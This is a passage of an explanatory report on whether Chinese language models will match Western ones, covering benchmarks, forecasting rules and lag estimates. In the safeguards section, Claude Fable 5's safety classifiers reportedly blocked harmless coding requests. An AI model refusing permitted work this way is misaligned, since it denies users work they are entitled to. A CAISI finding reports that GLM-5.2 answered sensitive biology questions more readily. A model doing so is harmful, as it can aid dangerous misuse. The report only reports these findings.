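# Will Chinese AI models soon match or surpass Western ones in science, cybersecurity and healthcare?

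## The Chinese and Western models being compared

Large language models are computer programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can write, reason, produce software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. American companies have built the most capable ones for years. Chinese companies have been catching up quickly, even though US-led restrictions block them from buying the most advanced chips, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In July 2026 a Chinese model called Kimi K3 came close enough to the American leaders that several commentators said the two countries were level. Some expected Chinese models to match Western ones in particular fields, such as cybersecurity, within months.

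### The laboratories

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is a Beijing startup with roughly 300 employees, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025, when its cheap R1 model upset stock markets around the world. Z.ai, which the Chinese press calls Zhipu, makes the GLM series. The technology group Alibaba makes the Qwen models and is also an investor in Moonshot, so the Chinese companies are not all separate rivals.

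Chinese models are nearly always compared with three American model families: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Mistral, a Paris company, also makes models, but the people arguing about Kimi K3 did not compare it with them. Claude Opus was Anthropic's flagship line until June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 replaced it. Anthropic built Fable 5 on another model, Claude Mythos 5, which is reputed to be the strongest model for computer security work. Only a small number of enterprises can use Mythos (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*).

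### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date, so a model can drop out of the frontier without getting any worse. Testers rank models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The independent tester Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into a single index. Arena, another evaluation company, instead asks people to compare two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one.

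Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. The total is a poor guide to how much computing a model needs for each word, because many recent models use only a small share of their parameters at a time. For example, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters but may use as few as 8 to 16 billion for each piece of text, according to *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* (Peng, 2026).

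An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, though running a large one takes a great deal of hardware. The files for Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot's licence requires large businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement (Willison, 2026). Publishing the weights alone does not make a model open source. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, points out in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that a developer can publish the weights but withhold the training data and the model's development history. A closed model stays on servers that its maker or the maker's partners control, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface.

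Two training methods come up often. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and other Chinese companies of doing this with Claude.

### The releases of 2026

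DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on 24 April (Muller, 2026, *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model*). The model was open-weight, and the Council on Foreign Relations (2026) judged that it trailed its American competitors on benchmarks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out in June and drew a warmer response. Willison (2026) titled his article *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. Kimi K3 followed on 16 July.

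Model rankings go out of date within months. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July, but by mid-September it had fallen to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. It scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 each for Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Willison (2026) remarked in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model had ever scored so high against the frontier, though K3.1 Pro's weights were still about to be released. The case that China had nearly drawn level was therefore stronger in October than in July. Within four weeks, however, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Google had released Gemini 4 Neon.

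Alibaba put Qwen4-Max on general sale on 16 November after a limited preview that began on the 11th, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Unlike earlier Qwen flagships, it is a closed model, as Stan (2026) notes in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Much of the writing about Kimi K3 treats "Chinese" and "open-weight" as the same thing, which is no longer accurate after Qwen4-Max. The monthly round-up from Xinhua, the state news agency, *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), also lists a new Baidu model and Z.ai's GLM-5.4, which can interpret images and extends the series' programming work to games, 3D modelling and mechanical design.

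| Date (2026) | Chinese release | Leading Western models at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | DeepSeek V4, preview (1.6 trillion parameters, open-weight) | Closed American models, ahead of V4 on benchmarks |
| 13 June | GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters; weights on 16 June) | Claude Fable 5, which succeeded Claude Opus 4.8 that month |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters; weights on 27 July) | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
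| August and September | GLM-5.3 (August), DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (September) | Newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI |
| 23 October | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November) | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon |
| November | Qwen4-Max (16 November; 2.4 trillion parameters, closed), GLM-5.4 | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon |

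### The reception of Kimi K3

The timing and the price both contributed to the shock. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese laboratory to approach the best American models for at least another six months, and Elon Musk had suggested the first quarter of 2027. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens (word fragments used to measure text) for Kimi K3, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5.

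Axios' first-day report, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), said the model "may rival" the best American systems. A day later, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* opened with the stronger claim that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." The article supported this with two of Arena's rankings. Kimi K3 had come first in frontend coding, the programming of the parts of a website that users see. In the broader text ranking, it had finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had already replaced in June. Axios acknowledged later in the article that OpenAI and Anthropic had newer systems on the way that could restore some of America's lead.

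Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, called it possibly "the single biggest release of the year" and said that open Chinese models were now surpassing closed American ones (Fortune, 2026). He based this on Arena's own frontend ranking and expected further results to support it.

Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". The usual estimate had put the best Chinese models six to eight months behind, but Fedasiuk thought the gap had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks", as quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. His title claims more than this estimate supports, since a model that is weeks behind has not quite caught up. In the South China Morning Post, the subheading of Shen (2026), *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is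 sparking anxiety*, says that Kimi K3 could narrow the gap "within 'weeks'". Fedasiuk had estimated the size of the gap, but the subheading presents his figure as the time in which the gap could narrow.

Others read the same numbers more cautiously. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) went through the results Moonshot had published on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose which results to present, so they probably flatter its model, yet Kimi K3 still lost to or tied with Fable 5, the strongest American model on the list, on about two-thirds of the benchmarks. Scientific American concluded that such results put Kimi K3 among the strongest systems "without showing that it has surpassed the leading American models". Even Xinhua, the Chinese state news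 agency, was more careful than Axios about rank. Its *China Focus* (2026) celebrated the release but reported that Kimi K3 was in third place, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The blogger thezvi was more sceptical in *On Kimi K3*, and thought that the model did better on benchmarks than in practical use and performed roughly as expected for a Kimi model of its size. On this view, the advance in July was large but continued an existing trend among Chinese laboratories, and Moonshot could not soon repeat it because much of the gain came from making the model bigger. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* said both that China had caught up and that Anthropic and OpenAI remained slightly ahead.

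Much of this disagreement is about what "caught up" means. A company choosing a model to buy may well consider a slightly weaker but much cheaper one to have caught up. The remaining gap matters to someone asking who will first reach a dangerous or valuable capability. In July, Kimi K3 still ranked behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in September, by which time Kimi K3 had slipped to ninth.

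### From code to every field

Moonshot advertised Kimi K3 for coding, knowledge work and reasoning. Its published results were especially good on web searches and business workflows. Commentators soon linked the model to other fields without citing any tests of it there.

On the day Kimi K3 was released, Gordon reported in Fortune Moonshot's claim that it performs "competitively" with Claude Fable 5, which derives from Mythos 5, the model known for security work. Gordon's argument at first depends on whether Moonshot's claims hold, but a few paragraphs later Gordon drops that condition and writes of the revelation that a Chinese developer has created "a Mythos-level model months ahead of schedule". The paragraphs in between don't discuss whether Kimi K3 can find or exploit software vulnerabilities. Even a model that equals Fable in everyday work could remain well short of Mythos in security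 work, because Anthropic had put guardrails on Fable to restrict its underlying security capabilities.

Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* also relies on the frontend ranking as evidence that Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. It then cites an April warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away. A reader could easily take Kimi K3 for an example of what the alliance feared, but Axios offers no security test of the model.

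Most of the forecasts that named people made about China's position are also general. Liu reports in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* that Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, was asked at a meeting in Beijing in January 2026 how likely a Chinese company was to overtake the American leaders within three to five years. Lin said "below 20 percent" and called even 20 percent "already very optimistic". He spoke half a year before Kimi K3, and the question was about overtaking, which is harder than drawing level. His estimate still deserves some weight because he was building one of the models in question and had a commercial reason to sound more hopeful. Landay declined to predict a winner when asked in July about the longer race.

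Rob Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains people in cybersecurity, gave the Washington Post a forecast for that field in July 2026. "We know," he said, that by the end of the year there would be "a Chinese open weight model that is on par with Mythos". Duncan's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* quotes Lee but gives no test result or calculation from him to support the forecast. It also reports that experts still saw the top American systems ahead in raw power. In the remarks above, Fedasiuk and Angelopoulos discussed AI in general or code, not medicine or laboratory science.

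Lee's forecast has a deadline of 31 December 2026 and specifies the model for comparison, but it doesn't define "on par". The term could mean the same score on a security benchmark, the same success in breaking into a defended network, or the same usefulness to a skilled attacker. Because Anthropic limits access to Mythos, few outsiders could run the comparison themselves.

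## Stating the prediction so that it can be settled

Nobody can check the prediction "Chinese models will soon match Western ones in science, cybersecurity and healthcare", because "soon", "match" and even "Chinese models" have several possible meanings. A forecaster who doesn't define these terms in advance can choose their meanings after seeing the results. Something like this happened to a published prediction about Chinese laboratories.

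### A prediction with two standards

The State of AI Report is an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich. Its 2025 edition predicted that within a year a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American-dominated frontier "on a major leaderboard", such as Arena (then called LMArena) or Artificial Analysis. The 2026 edition graded this a hit because, according to the report's *AI predictions for 2027*, Kimi K3 had reached first place in July on WebDev, Arena's frontend coding ranking. *AI predictions for 2027* adds that this was "not overall or sustained model supremacy".

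Before the grading, the same team had published a stricter standard in State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*: "A narrow subtask win does not clear the bar." The lead had to cover broad capability, last through routine leaderboard updates and be strong enough to change what practitioners think.

By that standard, first place in one coding category doesn't count. When the grade appeared in October, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) named Anthropic as the leader on the Artificial Analysis index and Google as the leader on Arena's general ranking. A grade of "partial", which was available to the team, would have fitted better, although the prediction required only "a major leaderboard" and WebDev is arguably one. The choice noticeably affected the team's record, since this was one of only two hits among the ten predictions it graded that year.

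RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by* (2024), a question on a crowd-forecasting site, left less room for dispute. It required a Chinese organisation's model to rank in the top three on Arena with the "Overall" category selected, and it defined a Chinese organisation by its headquarters, the location of its research or its ownership. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third on 23 January 2025 and the question resolved as Yes, although forecasters had put the chance at 30%. But a model in third place has not matched the leader, so a precisely worded question can still fail to measure what people want to know.

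### Which models to compare

Whether a Chinese model matches Western ones can depend on which Western models it is compared with, as a July test of office work shows. The test, AA-Briefcase, rates models on an Elo scale, as in chess, where a larger lead means a larger expected share of wins. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 1574 and Kimi K3 came second with 1543, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (1501), Claude Sonnet 5 (1388) and Claude Opus 4.8 (1347). Kimi K3 therefore scored 31 points below the best Western model but about 90 points above the average of these four Western models.

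Using the average makes some sense because many customers don't buy the strongest model, and a single surprise release moves an average only a little. However, the average depends on which models are included, and adding a weak one makes the target easier to reach without any Chinese model getting better. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* ranked the best model from each laboratory on 6 October. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro scored 55.2%, just above SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 but below Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 68.9%. A commentator could use the list to say either that China had passed a leading American company or that it was almost 14 points behind Google.

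Choosing a single Western company has the same weakness. Metaculus' *Will a Chinese model have a higher Arena Score* (2025) compared Chinese models only with Anthropic's, so it resolved as Yes regardless of how OpenAI's and Google's models performed. In October 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) correctly reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, though it still trailed Claude Opus 5.5. Comparing Chinese models with the best Western model is the fairest test of a claim about "Western models", and it avoids disputes over which ones to list.

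Whether to count unreleased models is harder to decide. Anthropic announced Fable 5 on 9 June, suspended it three days later because of US export controls and brought it back on 1 July, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). In mid-June Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5 first on another test of professional work but noted that the model was unavailable. If the suspension had lasted until late July, Kimi K3 would have been the best available model on AA-Briefcase.

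The question has to cover only models that anyone can buy or download if outsiders are to settle it, because they can't test unreleased models and any company can claim to have a better one in-house. This makes the comparison a less accurate picture of what the laboratories can do, since they hold some models back. It also excludes Claude Mythos 5, which gives Chinese models an easier target in cybersecurity than Rob Lee's forecast did.

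The prediction also needs a rule for hybrid models, which one side builds and the other trains further. Abacus.AI, an American company, made Smaug-Agentic by further training Kimi K3, a Chinese model. In August, Smaug-Agentic ranked fifth on the coding average of LiveBench, a benchmark whose makers regularly rewrite the questions, while Kimi K3 ranked ninth. The simplest rule is to count such models for neither side.

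### How close counts as a match

People use very different thresholds for calling models close, sometimes within one document. Stanford HAI (2026), the university institute behind the annual AI Index, called the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed" when the top American model led by 2.7%. The finding listed just before that one says that the gap between closed and open-weight models, which was 3.3%, had "reopened". The trends differed, but readers could not tell from the descriptions alone that the gaps were similar in size.

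One simple rule is to treat two models as equal if their scores differ by less than the margin of error. A benchmark is a sample of possible tasks, so a model's score depends partly on luck. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of its score is √(p(1−p)/n). The 95% margin of error on the difference between two models' scores is 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are their standard errors.

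The methodology of Artificial Analysis gives the size of each test, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gives the scores for late October. For the leading Western model against Kimi K3.1 Pro, the formula gives these margins:

- about 4 points on HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 exam questions from many subjects
- about 16 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 research tasks that a model carries out at a computer's command line
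- about 21 points on the hard part of CritPt v2, which has 40 research-level physics problems.

The true margins are probably narrower, because both models attempt the same tasks and the tester repeats the two smaller tests several times. Even so, the rule perversely makes a match easier to achieve on a smaller test. A Chinese model 20 points behind the leader in physics would count as its equal.

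Requiring a strictly higher score has the opposite problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on Terminal-Bench-Science and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 31 Elo points in July, which corresponds to winning about 54 of 100 comparisons. Faulty questions add to the uncertainty. Stanford HAI cites a review that found between 2% and 42% of questions invalid, depending on the benchmark.

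It is better to fix a margin in points before the results come in. Chinese models match Western ones in a field if the best released Chinese model scores no more than that margin below the best released Western model on the named test, and surpass them if it scores at least that margin above. With a margin of 10 points and a Western leader at 63%, a Chinese model would need at least 53% to match and at least 73% to surpass, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34%.

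### One test or several

On 27 October, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model Artificial Analysis had measured on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a general test of command-line work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, also run at the command line, it got little more than half the leader's score. A question about whether Chinese models match Western ones on "a leading benchmark" would have resolved as Yes that day, despite the gap on the science test.

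Requiring a Chinese model to lead every benchmark would be too strict, since no Western model does. Claude Opus 5.5 led three of the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index, and five other models shared the lead on the remaining six. A composite index would be a less strict measure, but its makers can change what goes into it. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap to the leader grew from three points to 12. In the Artificial Analysis Healthcare & Medical Index, 35% of the weight comes from general office work and the use of business software, so a model could raise its score by getting better at spreadsheets. A prediction based on one suitable test per field would be easier to settle, but it would leave out most of the field.

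The scoring rule within a test matters too. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models 161 questions about scientific images, three times each. The models looked similar when one correct answer in three tries was enough, but the top scorers were far more consistent. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 103 questions correctly all three times.

Tests can also stop being useful before a question closes. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that the American company OpenEvidence's model scored 100% on MedQA, a medical exam. A Chinese model can now match that score but not beat it. Lawrence (2023), in *When will a Chinese entity develop a model surpassing GPT-4's few-shot performance*, named a specific test, the multiple-choice exam MMLU, but Metaculus annulled the question two and a half years later. A question therefore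 needs a rule for what happens if the test changes or a model gets a perfect score.

### One day or a month

Prediction markets have set different rules for timing and ties. A market whose rules Struct reproduces pays out if a Chinese company has the top Arena text score "at any point" before the end of 2026. Accrue's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?* describes a market in which a tie for first place was enough. A contract on the exchange Kalshi depends on which company leads LiveBench's coding average at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December.

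If leading on any single day counts, a Yes is much more likely, because a laboratory can lead briefly just by releasing its model shortly before its rivals. Requiring an unbroken month in the lead would remove most of this effect of timing, but somebody would have to check the leaderboard every day. Requiring a lead on two checks, 30 days apart, is a reasonable compromise.

### Safeguards and settings

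The makers of closed models add safeguards that block dangerous requests, and these can lower test scores. When Fable 5 returned in July, it had new safety classifiers that also blocked some harmless coding and debugging requests. 商傳媒 reported that some experts thought its LiveBench coding score of 85.99 already reflected this blocking. Artificial Analysis marks some Claude results "with fallback", which presumably means another model answers when the safeguards block a request.

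This matters most in cybersecurity, where looking for a weakness to repair is much like looking for one to exploit. A Chinese model could match an American one on a security test simply because the American model refused some of the tasks. A public leaderboard can settle only how the products perform as sold, which is what someone choosing a tool to defend a company needs to know. Someone worried about what a government or laboratory could do with its own model would want to know the model's full ability, which outsiders can rarely measure.

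A model's score also depends heavily on how much computing it spends on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the October index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, between the two. The comparison should use each model's best published result and treat value for money as a separate question.

### Test scores and use in the world

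People care about test scores mainly because they hope or fear that higher scores will lead to discoveries, attacks or better care for patients. Predictions about these outcomes are much harder to settle within a year. The State of AI Report also predicted that AI agents would make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish. Several groups, including one at Zhejiang University in China, reported discoveries, but the graders marked the prediction only "partial" because researchers did not broadly agree on how significant the discoveries were. A prediction that an AI-driven attack would trigger an emergency debate at NATO or the UN got the same grade. The UN Security Council discussed AI risks, but the graders could not establish that an attack had caused the debate.

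Medicine has little evidence of this kind. According to the blog Virtual Uncle, Stanford's AI Index cites a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI, of which nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used actual clinical data. How much a model helps patients also depends on its price, regulation and hospitals' willingness to adopt it. A cheap Chinese model could help more patients than an American one that scores higher on every test.

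A forecast for the next three to twelve months can therefore be checked only against test results. If Chinese models match Western ones on tests, it would be more plausible that they are equally useful in a laboratory or hospital, but the results wouldn't prove it.

### Three questions for the forecast

For science, Terminal-Bench-Science is closer to real research than HLE-Diamond, half of which tests knowledge. It has only 70 tasks, so the margin needs to be wide, at 10 points, or seven tasks. For cybersecurity, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a Cyber Index in September that combines three benchmarks of finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The index measures defence, so a Yes would not show that Chinese models are as good as Western ones at breaking into networks.

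For healthcare, HealthBench Professional has 525 conversations, and each model writes four free-text replies to each. If scores on single conversations typically vary by about 30 points, the margin of error on the difference between two models' scores is about 4 points, so a 5-point margin for the prediction is reasonable. An OpenAI model grades the replies, and it could favour those written in the style of OpenAI's models.

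The same rules apply to all three questions. A Chinese model is one from an organisation that meets RAND's definition, and a Western model is one from a company headquartered in North America or Europe. The result must hold both on the settlement date and 30 days earlier. If Artificial Analysis replaces a test, the new test counts. If it drops the test without replacing it, or the best Western score passes 90%, the question is void.

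| Field | Question | Test | Margin | Source | Settlement dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Will the best released Chinese model match the best released Western model at scientific research tasks? | Terminal-Bench-Science | 10 points | Artificial Analysis' published results | 5 March, 5 June and 5 December 2027 |
| Cybersecurity | Will the best released Chinese model match the best released Western model at finding and fixing vulnerabilities? | Artificial Analysis Cyber Index | 5 points | The index's public leaderboard | 5 March, 5 June and 5 December 2027 |
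| Healthcare | Will the best released Chinese model match the best released Western model at replying to health conversations? | HealthBench Professional | 5 points | Artificial Analysis' published results | 5 March, 5 June and 5 December 2027 |

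## Measuring how many months Chinese models are behind

Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models anywhere from six weeks to eight months behind the best American ones. The estimates differ partly because the gap itself changed as Chinese laboratories released several stronger models between April and July. But much of the spread comes from how each analyst chooses the tests, combines the scores and converts the difference into time. The overall gap gives forecasters a starting point for science, cybersecurity and healthcare, but they still need to adjust it for evidence about each field.

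### Looking backward and looking forward

To measure how far behind a follower is, scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the capability that the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability. If a new Chinese model equals an American model released five months ago, the backward-looking gap is five months. The forward-looking gap is also five months only if Chinese laboratories now improve as fast as American ones did over those five months.

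Most published estimates are backward-looking, because analysts already know both release dates, whereas a forward-looking gap has to be forecast. The two can differ a lot. scaling01 put the backward-looking gap for Kimi K3 at about five months, but projected that Chinese models would take about 11 months from the April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview to match it.

Laboratories release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between the scores of two American ones. An analyst can count from the release of the weaker American model, from the release of the stronger one, or from the date when a smooth line through the American scores reaches the Chinese score. A gap counted back to one of these dates from the day of the estimate grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release, so an estimate made on launch day is the most favorable to Chinese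 models.

### Putting many tests on one scale

A simple average of test scores is a poor measure of progress over several years. Strong models now get nearly full marks on the older tests, and weak models get almost nothing on the newer ones. Few models have taken all of them. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Its basic formula is:

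p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − δ)))

Here p is the chance of success, θ is the model's ability, δ is the difficulty of the task and a is the slope, which measures how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Suppose a test has difficulty 150 and slope 0.2. A model with ability 155 would score about 73%, or about 92% if the slope were 0.5. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if enough other models link the tests.

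The research group Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It applies the formula to whole benchmarks, so p is a model's expected score on a benchmark. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Because the formula requires scores between 0 and 1, Epoch AI leaves out Elo rankings such as Arena's WebDev. The frontend ranking that set off the excitement about Kimi K3 therefore doesn't affect the model's ECI.

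The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a simpler version of the formula in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). This version applies to individual tasks and has no separate slope, so p depends only on θ − δ. CAISI also gives equal weight to each field it tests and to each benchmark within a field, while ECI gives more weight to benchmarks that carry more information about ability. The two scales can therefore rank the same models differently even if both testers run every test correctly.

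Both methods reduce a model's abilities to one number, which works well only if those abilities tend to rise together. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. An excellent medical model, for example, could score low.

### Seven months on average

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. To measure the gap on each day, its analysts took the best Chinese model and found the last date when the leading American model scored at most one point higher. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The average includes scores only up to about December 2025, before DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3.

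Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months between January and late May 2026. This is not directly comparable with the seven-month figure because they compared open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, although the best open-weight models in those months were Chinese. They also used a more lenient rule for when a model has caught up. Epoch AI refitted the index many times on randomly resampled benchmark scores, and counted an open model as level if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the refits. If the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would be six months.

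The open models were 8 ECI points behind on average. Epoch AI estimates that the American-led frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points take almost seven months. The figures of four, six and seven months therefore correspond to much the same gap in capability. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so if anything, that lag had grown slightly by early 2026.

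The scores and release dates that Epoch AI published for 1 September 2026 also show how long Chinese laboratories took to reach each American record, which is the forward-looking gap measured in hindsight.

| American record | Release | ECI | First Chinese model to reach it | Release | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 27 January 2026 | 9.4 |
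| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 27 January 2026 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | GLM-5.1 (150.9) | 7 April 2026 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | GLM-5.1 (150.9) | 7 April 2026 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | Qwen3.7-Max (153.6) | 19 May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | Kimi K3 (157.3) | 16 July 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | Kimi K3 (157.3) | 16 July 2026 | 5.3 |
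| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | None by 1 September | – | More than 5.9 |

In the seven completed cases, Chinese models took an average of seven months to catch up. The later cases look faster partly because the table can't yet include the slow cases among recent models. By September, GPT-5.4 Pro had gone almost six months without a Chinese equal, and nobody knew how long Chinese models would take to match GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) and Claude Fable 5 (162.5). Chinese laboratories may well have become somewhat quicker at catching up during 2026, but these scores don't show the gap suddenly collapsing, as some commentators described in July.

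### CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It found the model about eight months behind the American frontier and called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out one day earlier, scored 1260. The margin of error on each score was 28 points.

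That lead is easier to grasp as a difference in success rates. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point gap multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 10, so a 460-point gap multiplies them by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, its odds are 1 to 1, and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, which is a chance of about 93%. On an easier task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 99% of the time, so the same gap in ability would hardly be visible.

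According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's tests suggested that it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Since the model was the same, most of this six-month difference comes from the choice of tests.

Epoch AI's scores support CAISI's placement of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model has an ECI of 149.2, just below GPT-5 at 150. But Epoch AI's one-point rule gives a lag of six and a half months, compared with eight and a half when counting from the release of GPT-5. The rule starts the count only when an American model clearly passed DeepSeek V4 Pro's level, which GPT-5 Pro did in October 2025.

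They disagree about which Chinese model was best at the time. Epoch AI scored Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro, slightly higher, at 151.0. With Kimi K2.6 as the leading Chinese model, the gap on the day DeepSeek V4 appeared was only a little over five months.

CAISI found a shorter lag for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release on 16 June, with overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025. That makes the backward-looking gap about six months. In cybersecurity, CAISI placed the model level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was then about four months old.

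Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which were both at most two months old at the time. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. GLM-5.2 also did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

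The assessment covered safety as well as ability. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack with hidden malicious instructions than other open-weight models, but it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Neither result affects the estimate of how many months Chinese models are behind.

In an earlier evaluation, in late 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It solved 56% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, against 67% for Claude Opus 4, which was five and a half months older. Together, CAISI's evaluations suggest that the gap narrowed in the spring of 2026, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

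### Kimi K3: six weeks or five months

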